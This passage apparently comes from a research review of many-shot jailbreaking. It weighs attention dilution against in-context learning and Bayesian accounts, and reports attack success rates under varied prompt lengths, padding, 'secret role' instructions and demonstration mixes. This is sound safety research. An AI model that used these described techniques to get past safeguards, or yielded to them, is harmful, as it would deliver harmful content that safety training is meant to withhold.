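Repeated examples can help separate the two mechanisms. Copies of a demonstration add no new samples to average, but they still take attention from a fixed token. When Jiang and colleagues lengthened prompts with copies, accuracy barely changed, whereas new examples improved it. This fits averaging, though most of the dilution may already have happened before the copies were added. If the fixed token has no advantage in attention score, its share of attention falls to 6% after 15 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues jailbroke Llama models with copies of one harmless exchange, which fits dilution better.

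### If the fixed token carries a safety signal

Anil and colleagues do not say what the start-of-sequence token contributes. The argument below adds to their model the assumption that a fixed token supports refusal.

Suppose the fixed token contributes 10 units along the refusal direction and the demonstrations contribute nothing. With $s = 4$, the head's output along that direction is 9.8 units at one demonstration, 7.7 at 16 and 1.8 at 256. If the model refuses whenever this output is above 5, it stops refusing at about 55 demonstrations. It has learned nothing from them, so any other text that received the same attention would have had the same effect.

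Now reverse the roles. The fixed token contributes nothing, each demonstration contributes −10 units, and some other part of the model adds a constant 10. The total is

$$10 - 10\,(1 - a_n) = 10\,a_n$$

These are the same values, and refusal ends at the same point. But here the content of the demonstrations is the only cause, as the in-context learning explanation requires. The success rate and the total refusal component would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require a test that replaces the demonstrations with benign padding.

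The start-of-sequence token is a poor candidate for a signal about a particular request. It comes first, and attention only reaches backwards, so its vector is the same whatever the user asks. At most it could add a constant bias towards refusal. Safety instructions at the start of a prompt also cannot reflect a request that comes later. The tokens of the harmful request can carry information about it, and their number also stays fixed as demonstrations are added. The formula for $a_n$ applies to them if their combined weight replaces $e^s$. However, their vectors can change as demonstrations are added, because the request comes after the demonstrations and can attend to them.

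### The measured exponents

The toy model predicts that each doubling of the number of demonstrations, $n$, should eventually halve the distance between the success probability and its limit. If that limit is above zero, the negative log-likelihood should also approach its floor as $1/n$, because the logarithm is smooth there.

Most of the available slopes are much shallower. Anil and colleagues do not print their exponents, but their plotted scores for malicious requests stay between roughly 400 and 560 as demonstrations increase from 1 to 64. If the floor is zero, the exponent is at most about 0.1. Ackerman and Panickssery found a slope of −0.013 for insults on Llama 3.1 8B before their extra training, which corresponds to an exponent of a few hundredths at most. In-context learning on harmless tasks can be just as gradual. In one fit from *Video models are in-context learners* (2026),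 errors fall by 5.9% with each doubling of examples, an exponent of about 0.09. The psychopathy questions are an exception. Their plotted scores span about four orders of magnitude across the five models, so some of those exponents are probably close to or above 1.

A high floor can make a $1/n$ curve look shallow. A score of $400 + 100/n$ falls by only a fifth between 1 and 64 demonstrations, and a straight line between those two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of about −0.05. But 94% of the total fall happens by the sixteenth demonstration, and the curve then flattens visibly, so it poorly matches scores that keep falling along a nearly straight line. Ackerman and Panickssery's fits have no floor term, so their slopes can't show how much a floor contributes.

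Dilution can also produce a shallow slope when $n$ is well below $e^s$, because the fixed token's share hardly changes in that range. If the token scores 8 points above each demonstration, its share falls only from almost 1 to 0.92 over the first 256 demonstrations. The average slope is about −0.015, close to the figure for insults. A single head gives a curve that bends downwards, but a sum over many heads with widely spread scores can approximate a straight line with any exponent between 0 and 1. The dilution term could therefore fit almost any shallow curve, so a good fit would be weak evidence for dilution.

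The derivation also holds only near the limit. In the malicious-use tests, the scores fell by tens of units, and a fall of just 10 units means the reply is about 22,000 times more likely. A small correction to a fixed probability cannot describe a change of that size. Applying the same expansion to the score instead avoids this problem, but it still requires the head's output to be close to its final value.

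It is also doubtful that the model attends equally to all demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues corrupted one demonstration at a time and found that errors in later ones did more damage. If each demonstration gets 90% of the weight of the one after it, the average is always at least as noisy as an even average of 19 demonstrations, so adding more eventually stops reducing the noise. Corrupting a demonstration also disturbed the representation of the next one, so the summaries in stage 1 are not fully independent.

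Anil and colleagues left testing both mechanisms to future work. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still described the mechanism behind many-shot jailbreaking as unexplained, then offered their own account.

### Power laws from other sources

Power laws also appear in systems that have neither of the toy model's mechanisms. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) analyses an ideal predictor that sees tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. When the coin is fair, the predictor's expected loss approaches the minimum as a power law in the number of tosses, with an exponent of 1. The predictor improves by learning the bias, and the calculation involves no attention head. Transformers trained on many such coins also showed a power law.

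Repeated attempts can produce a power law without any learning. If a request succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. But requests differ in difficulty. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is close to $1/k$ for large $k$. The power law comes entirely from averaging over easy and hard requests. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), power laws fitted repeated attempts by small Pythia models at mathematics problems, with exponents from 0.19 to 0.29. They also fitted repeated jailbreak attempts on several leading models, though not on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

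Some apparent power laws may not have a fixed exponent either. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) measured the local exponent for repeated jailbreak attempts and found that it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without leveling off. A straight line fitted to a short stretch of that curve would give an exponent that depended mostly on which stretch was chosen.

Arora and colleagues found that their Bayesian formula fitted the data about as well as a power law, even though the formula approaches its limit exponentially. They concluded that language models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, without claiming to have proved that the models learn that way. Similarly, the power law in many-shot jailbreaking is evidence that the attack and harmless in-context learning share a mathematical form, but averaging and dilution both produce that form, so the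 curve is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

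## Context length versus the content of the demonstrations

In the experiments that produced the power law, prompts with more demonstrations were also longer. To separate the effect of length from that of the demonstrations, researchers have compared prompts of similar length with different contents. The results conflict, partly because the experiments differ in more than length and content.

### Demonstrations on the wrong topic

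Anil and colleagues took the final request from the deception category and varied the categories of the demonstrations. With on-topic demonstrations, attack success rose with the number of demonstrations, as usual. Demonstrations from the discrimination category alone did not work. A mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as the on-topic demonstrations.

With the same number of demonstrations, the three kinds of prompt should have been similar in length, so length can't explain why one of them failed. Variety alone can't explain it either, because the on-topic demonstrations also came from a single category. That counts against feature interference, which predicts that varied text does more damage. In-context learning fits better, because examples of one kind of misconduct may teach the model to comply with that kind only, while examples of several kinds suggest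 a general habit.

It is less clear how well the habit transfers across topics. When the team repeated the test for all four categories, mixed demonstrations were less effective than on-topic ones in most of them, although they still succeeded more often as their number increased.

### Equal lengths, different contents

Kim and colleagues ran a much larger comparison and concluded that length is the main factor. They tested chat versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, all from 2024, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 harmful requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o had all refused without demonstrations. They ran each test five times, with the demonstrations in a different order each time, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies.

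They filled the prompts with several kinds of material:

- harmful questions with compliant answers
- harmless questions with helpful answers
- an equal mix of the two
- copies of a single exchange
- essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham
- lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin-like text that designers use as a placeholder, either as running text or laid out as questions and answers

Kim and colleagues compared three instructions, each placed at the start of the prompt. The "safe" instruction described an ordinary helpful chatbot, the "secret role" instruction told the model that its restrictions no longer applied, and the third was a known jailbreak. They used harmful demonstrations for this comparison, then kept the secret-role instruction for the remaining experiments.

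With the two malicious instructions, success typically went through three phases. It rose at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and in some models rebounded near the maximum length. These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

| Harmful demonstrations | Safe instruction | Secret role | Known jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 87 |
| 2 | 0 | 49 | 91 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
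| 32 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 128 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 256 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 512 | 78 | 88 | 78 |

The early successes depend on the malicious instruction, since they don't occur with the safe one. By 32 demonstrations, the choice of instruction hardly matters. One possible reason is that the attack itself is diluted, because the instruction stays the same length at the start of the prompt while the text after it grows. The harmful demonstrations may also make the attack easier to recognise. Eight of them reduced the success rate with the secret-role instruction to 4%, but it was still 90% after eight harmless demonstrations of similar length.

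With the safe instruction, the rebound is the main effect that remains, and its size varies greatly between models. At 512 demonstrations, success was 92% on Qwen 2.5 7B, 22% on the 14B version, 4% on the 72B version, and zero on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen 2.5 7B, success was only 10% at 256 demonstrations, so nearly all of the rise came with the last doubling. This suggests that something changes near the end of the context window. But Kim and colleagues report results for the safe instruction only with harmful demonstrations, so their results don't show whether harmless text of the same length would also cause the jump.

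### What the contents changed at full length

The secret-role experiments include every kind of material. These are the success rates at about 128,000 tokens, in percent:

| Contents | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful demonstrations | 87 | 14 | 85 |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 50 | 1 | 68 |
| Harmless demonstrations | 71 | 4 | 33 |
| Essays | 68 | 16 | 15 |
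| Meaningless running text | 18 | 27 | 95 |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10 | 12 | 76 |
| One harmful exchange repeated | 4 | 0 | 79 |
| One harmless exchange repeated | 8 | 0 | 85 |

(The figure for harmful demonstrations on Llama 3.1 70B is 85% here and 88% in the earlier table because it comes from a different set of runs.)

The numbers in each column should be similar if length were the main factor, but they range from 15% to 95% on Llama 3.1 70B and from 4% to 87% on Qwen 2.5 7B. The other three models stayed at or below 13% whatever the prompt contained.

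The results show that harmful content is unnecessary when a malicious instruction is present. Meaningless text was the most effective material on Llama 3.1 70B. At full length on that model, harmful demonstrations succeeded 85% of the time and harmless ones 33%, which contradicts Kim and colleagues' statement that harmless demonstrations consistently beat harmful ones on Llama models at every length.

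Content made an even clearer difference in a separate test on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time after 512 different harmful demonstrations, but only 1% of the time after 512 copies of one harmful exchange and 3% after 512 copies of a harmless one. This fits in-context learning, because copies add little new to learn from. On Llama 3.1 70B, however, copies worked about as well as varied demonstrations, so the models do not seem to share a single mechanism.

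The topic of the demonstrations had no consistent effect in these experiments, which appears to conflict with the mismatch result. Kim and colleagues suggest that their public datasets may have been less novel to the models than the freshly generated examples Anil and colleagues used. A simpler difference is that Kim and colleagues used the same 50 requests throughout and did not exclude those on the same topic as the demonstrations, so they never tested a complete mismatch.

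### More demonstrations in the same space

In-context learning predicts that success should rise if more demonstrations fit into a prompt of fixed length. Kim and colleagues tested this with harmful exchanges of about 1,024, 256 or 64 tokens each. Multiplying the number of exchanges by their length makes it possible to line up the results for Llama 3.1 70B, again in percent:

| Approximate prompt length | Long exchanges | Medium exchanges | Short exchanges |
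|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 61 | 34 | 73 |
| 4,000 tokens | 8 | 0 | 46 |
| 16,000 tokens | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| 64,000 tokens | 3 | 4 | 31 |
| 128,000 tokens | 88 | 85 | 80 |

At full length, using 16 times as many demonstrations made no useful difference. This is the study's best evidence for a length effect, and in-context learning alone does not predict it.

The middle rows look different. At 16,000 tokens, attacks with about 256 short exchanges succeeded 54% of the time, while those with 16 long ones succeeded 2%. Kim and colleagues say that density affects only when the decline begins, but the difference at this fixed length is large. The number of demonstrations may matter after all, or short answers may trigger fewer refusals because they contain less harmful detail. The pattern was less regular on Qwen 2.5 14B, where the three figures at 16,000 tokens were 2%, 28% and 19%.

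### Prose and the habit of answering

Harmless demonstrations are an imperfect control for length because they can teach a habit of answering. With the secret-role instruction, one harmless exchange of about 250 tokens raised the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 70B from 3% to 83%. The exchange was so short that its length is very unlikely to explain the increase. Perhaps the assistant appears to have accepted the malicious instruction when it responds normally afterward.

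Essays contain no assistant, so they cannot teach this habit. Even so, the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 70B rose from 3% with 512 tokens of essays to 86% with 4,096 and 91% with 8,192. Something about the added text made the malicious instruction more effective, but only up to a point, and by 128,000 tokens the rate had fallen back to 15%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it peaked at 44% and then fell to zero. On Qwen 2.5 7B, by contrast, it stayed below 15% until it jumped to 68% at full length.

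Harmless text without a malicious instruction seems to have much less effect, at least on newer models. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 openly harmful requests inside harmless contexts as a control for a different attack. Across 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average share of safe outcomes was 100% with no added context, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash was the main exception, falling to 55%. The layout differs from a many-shot attack because the harmful request was part of the context and a neutral question came last. The contexts were also shorter than those at which Kim and colleagues saw the rebound.

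Harmful demonstrations made the Llama 3.1 8B base model more vulnerable and harmless ones did not, as in-context learning would predict. The chat version resisted harmful demonstrations better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta's training against many-shot attacks could explain at least the greater resistance to harmful demonstrations. If so, the weakness of harmful demonstrations on the smaller Llama models reflects that defence and is little evidence of how the attack works on an undefended model.

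### Do harmless demonstrations help or hinder?

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested for the general habit of answering that Kim and colleagues suspect, this time without a malicious instruction. They mixed harmful and harmless demonstrations in prompts of up to 128 exchanges, each ending with one of 1,404 harmful requests. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B.

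Compliance generally rose on Llama, OLMo and Gemma as harmful demonstrations replaced harmless ones and the total stayed fixed. GPT-OSS-20B resisted nearly everything, and its rates varied little. If models learned only that the assistant always complies, both kinds of demonstration should count equally and the replacement should have no effect. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* also reports that compliance rises with the harmful share on models that accept images.

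Dai and Patel then fixed the number of harmful demonstrations, $N_h$, and added harmless ones, $N_b$. They fitted the probability of compliance, $P$, with

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b+1)$$

The sign of $\beta_2$ shows whether harmless demonstrations help the attack (positive) or hinder it (negative). It was −0.178 for Llama and −0.201 for Gemma. With natural logarithms, adding 31 harmless demonstrations cuts Gemma's odds of complying roughly in half. The effect on OLMo was not statistically significant, and GPT-OSS-20B had a small positive value of 0.032.

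Adding harmless demonstrations also makes the prompt longer. If length weakened refusals on its own, compliance should have risen, but it fell on two models and barely changed on a third. With 64 exchanges, a quarter of them harmful, Llama's compliance was 10.5 percentage points lower than with no demonstrations. Length may still have some effect that the harmless content outweighed.

The researchers considered whether the harmful and harmless examples differed in some other way. They had a model rewrite the harmful questions as safe ones with the same sentence structure, and matched the lengths of the exchanges more closely. On Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance still rose with the share of harmful examples. The same was true when the harmless questions were on sensitive topics. Compliance apparently depended on whether the assistant in the examples had complied with a harmful request.

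Order also mattered. With 32 demonstrations of each kind, the attack was strongest when the harmful ones came last, next to the request. On Gemma, moving them from first to last strengthened the attack by 35 percentage points, with identical content and length.

An earlier training stage of OLMo behaved more as Kim and colleagues suggest. After supervised fine-tuning alone, $\beta_2$ was 0.092, so harmless demonstrations made harmful compliance more likely. The effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. A model can therefore carry over a general habit of answering from harmless examples to harmful requests, but later training may prevent this. This could explain some of the disagreement between the two studies, but not all of it, because both tested Llama 3.1 8B. On that model, the more obvious difference between the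 studies is the malicious instruction.

### Lost ability can look like safety

A success rate depends on two things that can both change with length: whether the model refuses, and whether it can still do what it was asked. If $r(L)$ is the share of requests it refuses at length $L$, and $u(L)$ is the share of its other replies that are usable, the attack success rate is

$$S(L) = \left(1 - r(L)\right)u(L)$$

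Suppose refusals fall from 90% to 50% as a prompt grows, while the usable share of the remaining replies falls from 100% to 20%. The success rate is 10% at both lengths, so it doesn't reflect a serious loss of safety. A more lenient judge that counted every non-refusal as a success would show a rise from 10% to 50%, although most of the extra replies would be useless.

Kim and colleagues probably used a judge closer to the lenient kind. They asked GPT-4o to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, and told it that agreement probably meant a harmful reply. The judge was more than 96% accurate in a check on exchanges from public datasets, but those were not replies to 128,000-token prompts, where a failing model might produce text that neither refuses nor helps. The rebound could include such replies, and lost ability could also have caused part of the falling phase. Kim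 and colleagues link that phase to earlier findings that models perform worse on long inputs.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, measured how large that loss can be. They also used Paul Graham's essays as padding, placing them between the description of a problem and the question about it. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite exactly 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Blank space of the same length lowered GPT-4o's MMLU accuracy by one percentage point and Claude 3.5's by about 68, so the same padding can distort success rates very differently across models.

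In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tracked both refusal and ability in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a search engine. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. The researchers used the easiest versions of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions, to make sure the models could do them. They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding.

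With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok 4 Fast's rate fell. The abstract gives about 10%, while the main text describes a fall by half.

Both models also became much worse at the tasks themselves, so those figures alone don't show that GPT-4.1-nano became safer or Grok 4 Fast more dangerous. Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its score on harmful ones also fell sharply, so an attacker would have gained little from the drop in refusals. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40% on harmless tasks and to about a third of its original level on harmful ones. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. A model might also refuse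 because it has lost track of its task.

The other two models degraded less. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points on harmless tasks. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its score on harmful tasks rose and its refusals fell slightly. This small effect is the only one in the study that looks like weaker safety with ability mostly intact. Near the model's length limit, its refusals rose sharply again. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

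The kind of padding also affected the results. Coherent text lowered GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks the least, random tokens lowered it more, and descriptions of other tasks lowered it the most. Padding after the task usually lowered scores more than padding before it. Some results may also reflect the hosting companies' safety filters, whose effects the researchers could not separate from the models' own behaviour.

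### What success rates miss

On Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood of harmful replies fell steadily as the number of harmful demonstrations increased, while the success rate stayed close to zero. They took this as a reason not to use likelihood, but it also shows that the success rate did not reflect a change in the model's predictions.

Their choice of requests made this more likely. They removed every request that any of the screening models answered, which left only those the models refused most firmly. Requests that a model only narrowly refuses should be the first it starts to answer. Dai and Patel did not filter their requests this way, and Llama 3.1 8B complied with 34% of them before seeing any demonstrations. The filter may also help explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found that 28 to 48 demonstrations worked fairly often on the same model,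 whereas Kim and colleagues had no success with 512.

A stronger objection to likelihood, from Kim and colleagues, is that the score tends to improve with any added context. The remedy is to measure the likelihood of the same harmful reply after benign padding of equal length, and to score the reply's opening words separately.

### A cleaner experiment

A factorial design could test every combination of prompt length (8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens) and number of harmful demonstrations (0, 8 or 64). Each demonstration would be about 100 tokens long, and ordinary prose would fill the rest of the prompt. If length weakens refusals, compliance should rise with prompt length even without demonstrations. If the model learns from the demonstrations, compliance should rise with their number at each length. The design would also show whether the two factors interact. For example, eight demonstrations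 might produce compliance in a long prompt but not in a short one.

Several things would have to stay the same across all nine combinations:

- **The instruction.** It should be an ordinary one, or absent.
- **The layout.** The prose should come first, so that the demonstrations stay next to the request and the request stays next to the reply.
- **The requests.** They should include borderline ones as well as those that models always refuse.
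- **The topic of the prose.** Shah and colleagues built their attack from padding on the same topic as the request, so the topic may matter as well as the length.

A second version of the experiment would replace the prose with harmless demonstrations, to measure the effect of showing the model an assistant that answers everything. In both versions, the researchers would record refusals, usable harmful replies and the likelihood of the opening words. They would also end the same prompts with harmless questions to measure any loss of ability.

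Related fields already have experiments of this kind. *LongGuard* (2026) compares diluted with repeated harmful text in safety classifiers. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested whether small models could find a fact in a long text, keeping the length and the position of the fact fixed. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 1.5B found the fact at least 96% of the time when the surrounding text was neutral filler, but at most 21% of the time when it was statements in the same format, some of which contradicted the fact. Liu's results concern retrieval, so they do not show that neutral text leaves refusals intact.

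Liu's experiments also show that some apparently neutral controls themselves reduce accuracy. Hiding the filler from the model's attention, while leaving the fact at its original distance from the question, lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, though the same filler did not lower accuracy when it was visible. On MMLU, about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut the model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas visible neutral text cut it only to 57.5%.

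Nobody appears to have run the full design on refusals. Dai and Patel come closest, because they varied harmful and harmless demonstrations separately and used no malicious instruction. But their prompts grew longer with each demonstration, they never used plain prose, and they counted refusals without checking whether the other replies were usable. Kim and colleagues used prose, but only after a malicious instruction. Repeating Dai and Patel's experiment with essays in place of the harmless demonstrations would fill the largest gap.

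## In-context learning as an update of the model's beliefs

The power law describes how the attack's effectiveness grows with the number of demonstrations but doesn't explain why. Bayesian accounts offer an explanation that treats the model as uncertain about what kind of assistant is speaking. In these accounts, safety training makes an assistant that complies with harmful requests very unlikely, but each demonstration makes it more likely, and after enough of them the model continues the conversation as that assistant would. "Belief" here means only the weight that the model's predictions give to each kind of behaviour.

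In *The persona selection model*, a 2026 essay, researchers at Anthropic apply the idea to chat models in general. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that later training narrows the choice to plausible versions of one character, the Assistant. Several versions remain possible, so the conversation can still make some more likely and others less. On this view, a many-shot jailbreak supplies "overwhelming evidence" that the Assistant complies with all requests.

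### Prior odds and evidence

Write $h$ for the behaviour of an assistant that complies with harmful requests and $s$ for the behaviour of one that refuses them. If the demonstrations $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are independent given the behaviour, Bayes' rule says

$$\frac{P(h \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)}{P(s \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(s)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid h)}{P(d_i \mid s)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. Each fraction in the product is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the demonstration is under $h$ than under $s$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each demonstration adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds.

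Suppose $h$ has a prior probability of 0.001 and every demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 2:

| Demonstrations | Odds of $h$ to $s$ | Probability of $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 to 31 | 3.1% |
| 10 | about even | 51% |
| 15 | 33 to 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 1,050 to 1 | 99.9% |

Each demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds, but nearly all of the change in probability comes between the fifth and the fifteenth. Lowering the prior does little to stop the attack in this example. If the prior is ten times smaller, the attacker needs between three and four extra demonstrations, and if it is a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs ten.

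Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general result of this kind. They split a model's output into a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part with prior weight $w$. If each sentence of bad behaviour adds at least $\beta$ to the log-odds on average, then some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

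sentences brings the model's behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad part's. However small $w$ is, the length stays finite unless $w$ is zero.

The analysis also covers live conversations, where the model's own refusals count as evidence of good behaviour and the attacker needs extra text to outweigh them. Many-shot jailbreaking doesn't need this extra text because the attacker also writes the assistant's replies.

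In a test of agreeableness in Llama 2 13B chat, the tipping point calculated from the fitted values was about three sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour actually changed. Nobody can extract the "bad part" of a model directly, so the researchers substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly.

### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora and colleagues turned Bayes' rule into a curve that they could fit to measurements. Let behaviour $m$ have prior $\rho_m$ and give each demonstration the probability $P_m$. After $n$ demonstrations its weight is proportional to $\rho_m P_m^n$. The probability of one more example of the same kind is the weighted average of the $P_m$:

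$$p(n) = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}$$

Real demonstrations contain many tokens and differ in how informative they are, so the researchers multiplied $n$ by a fitted number $K$, the learning efficiency. With two behaviours, the law becomes

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

Here $\rho_+$ is the prior of the demonstrated behaviour and $\rho_-$ that of the alternative. The per-example probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the chances that each behaviour would produce the demonstrated reply. $P_+$ is also the ceiling that the curve approaches after many demonstrations. The two behaviours have equal weight at

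$$n = \frac{\log(\rho_-/\rho_+)}{K \log(P_+/P_-)}$$

With the earlier prior of 0.001 and a likelihood ratio of 2, this gives about 10 demonstrations if $K$ is 1 and about 100 if $K$ is 0.1.

The number of demonstrations an attack needs depends heavily on $K$. A likelihood ratio of 2 is implausibly low for a model that almost never complies. Suppose the harmful behaviour produces a compliant reply with probability 0.8 and the safe one with probability 0.0008. Each demonstration should then multiply the odds by 1,000, and one would be enough to overcome the prior. Setting $K$ to 0.1 reduces the factor to $1{,}000^{0.1}$, or about 2, and the attack needs ten demonstrations again. A small $K$ therefore means that the model learns far more slowly than an ideal observer would from the same evidence, and the law does not explain why.

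The derivation also assumes that all the demonstrations are identical. Read literally, the law implies that copies of one exchange should work as well as varied exchanges, which was false for Gemini 1.5 Pro in Kim and colleagues' tests. Arora and colleagues intend the law only as a description of average behaviour.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* uses a similar model but subtracts a penalty for every pair of similar demonstrations. More varied demonstrations did work better in its experiments. With eight harmful text demonstrations, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 26% of the time when all eight came from one category of harm and 42% of the time when each came from a different one.

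### What alignment changes

Arora and colleagues asked whether safety training removes a model's knowledge of a bad behaviour or only lowers the model's prior on it. They first trained small GPT-2-style networks on strings of symbols from five random processes, each supplying an equal share of the data. As expected, the fitted priors were roughly equal. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on only one process, so that the other four represented suppressed behaviours, and tried to bring those four back with demonstrations.

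Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left most of what the networks had learned about the suppressed processes intact, so demonstrations could bring them back. Heavier fine-tuning did suppress them, and larger networks needed more of it. Direct preference optimisation changed the per-example probabilities of all five processes, including the favoured one. Training can therefore change more than the prior, at least in small networks.

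Arora and colleagues next fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior of all four unsafe behaviours tested, but enough demonstrations still raised their weight close to its maximum. They concluded that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". Anil and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning changed the intercept but not the exponent.

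The other fitted numbers complicate that conclusion:

| Task | $K$, base | $K$, tuned | $P_+$, base | $P_+$, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with HarmBench requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Common-sense questions (harmless) | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

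(The personality rows have two values of $P_+$ because the researchers fitted each trait together with its opposite.)

If tuning had changed only the prior, the base and tuned columns would match. On the personality questions, the efficiency fell by more than half and the ceiling rose. The harmless questions show a similar pattern, so this is probably a general effect of learning to answer in the expected format. HarmBench went the other way. The ceiling on compliance fell by more than half, which looks like a change in the harmful behaviour itself, while the efficiency more than doubled. ($K$ alone does not give the speed of learning, which also depends on $P_-$.)

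Wolf and colleagues found another sign that alignment affects more than the prior. Their estimate of $\beta$, the evidence in each bad sentence, was five times larger for the aligned Llama 2 model than for the pretrained one. They conjecture that alignment made bad behaviour rarer but also easier to recognise, so that each example counted for more. The data support the weaker claim that alignment makes harmful behaviour unlikely at the start but still learnable in context.

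### How well the law fits

The four competing curves had nearly equal average errors, but their errors varied widely between tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the Bayesian law's error was between 0.015 and 0.024 for the personality questions but 0.19 for HarmBench. Its HarmBench error was 0.35 on Llama 3.1 405B and 1.21 on Gemma 2B. The error is the typical miss divided by the average value being fitted, so an error above 1 means that the typical miss was larger than that average. The other three curves did just as badly on Gemma 2B.

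The HarmBench measure was also narrow, since the researchers recorded only the probability of one fixed compliant opening rather than judging whole replies. The law therefore fits best where the answer is "yes" or "no", and worst on the requests that matter most for jailbreaking.

The Bayesian law had a clear advantage only when extrapolating from the first 5% of a curve on the synthetic data. That advantage depends on a simplification that gives several of the per-example probabilities the same value. Without the simplification, the law had an error of 0.182, the worst of any version tested. When the researchers fitted the first half of each curve instead, the Bayesian law performed best for only one of the five network sizes.

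Arora and colleagues also argue that Anil and colleagues' toy model of attention cannot capture the real mechanism, because it produces only plain power laws, while curves that level off at both ends fit better. This objection is weak, because the two kinds of curve fit almost equally well and the dilution term in the toy model does level off at both ends.

### Steering and demonstrations add up

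Bigelow and colleagues tested a more specific prediction by changing a model's activations as well as its prompt. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs, as Arditi and colleagues did to make models refuse harmless requests. Bigelow and colleagues built each vector by subtracting the average activations for one answer from those for the opposite answer. They then varied the vector's strength, $m$, where negative values push the model away from the target behaviour.

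They treat steering as a change in the prior and demonstrations as evidence. For an ideal learner, $N$ equally informative demonstrations would supply evidence in proportion to $N$. To match the power law in earlier measurements, the researchers assumed that the $n$th demonstration contributes an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The total is then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{N^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

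which grows more slowly than $N$ when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the probability of the target behaviour, the full model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ is the prior log-odds, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the tipping point, the number of demonstrations at which the target behaviour becomes as likely as its opposite:

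$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

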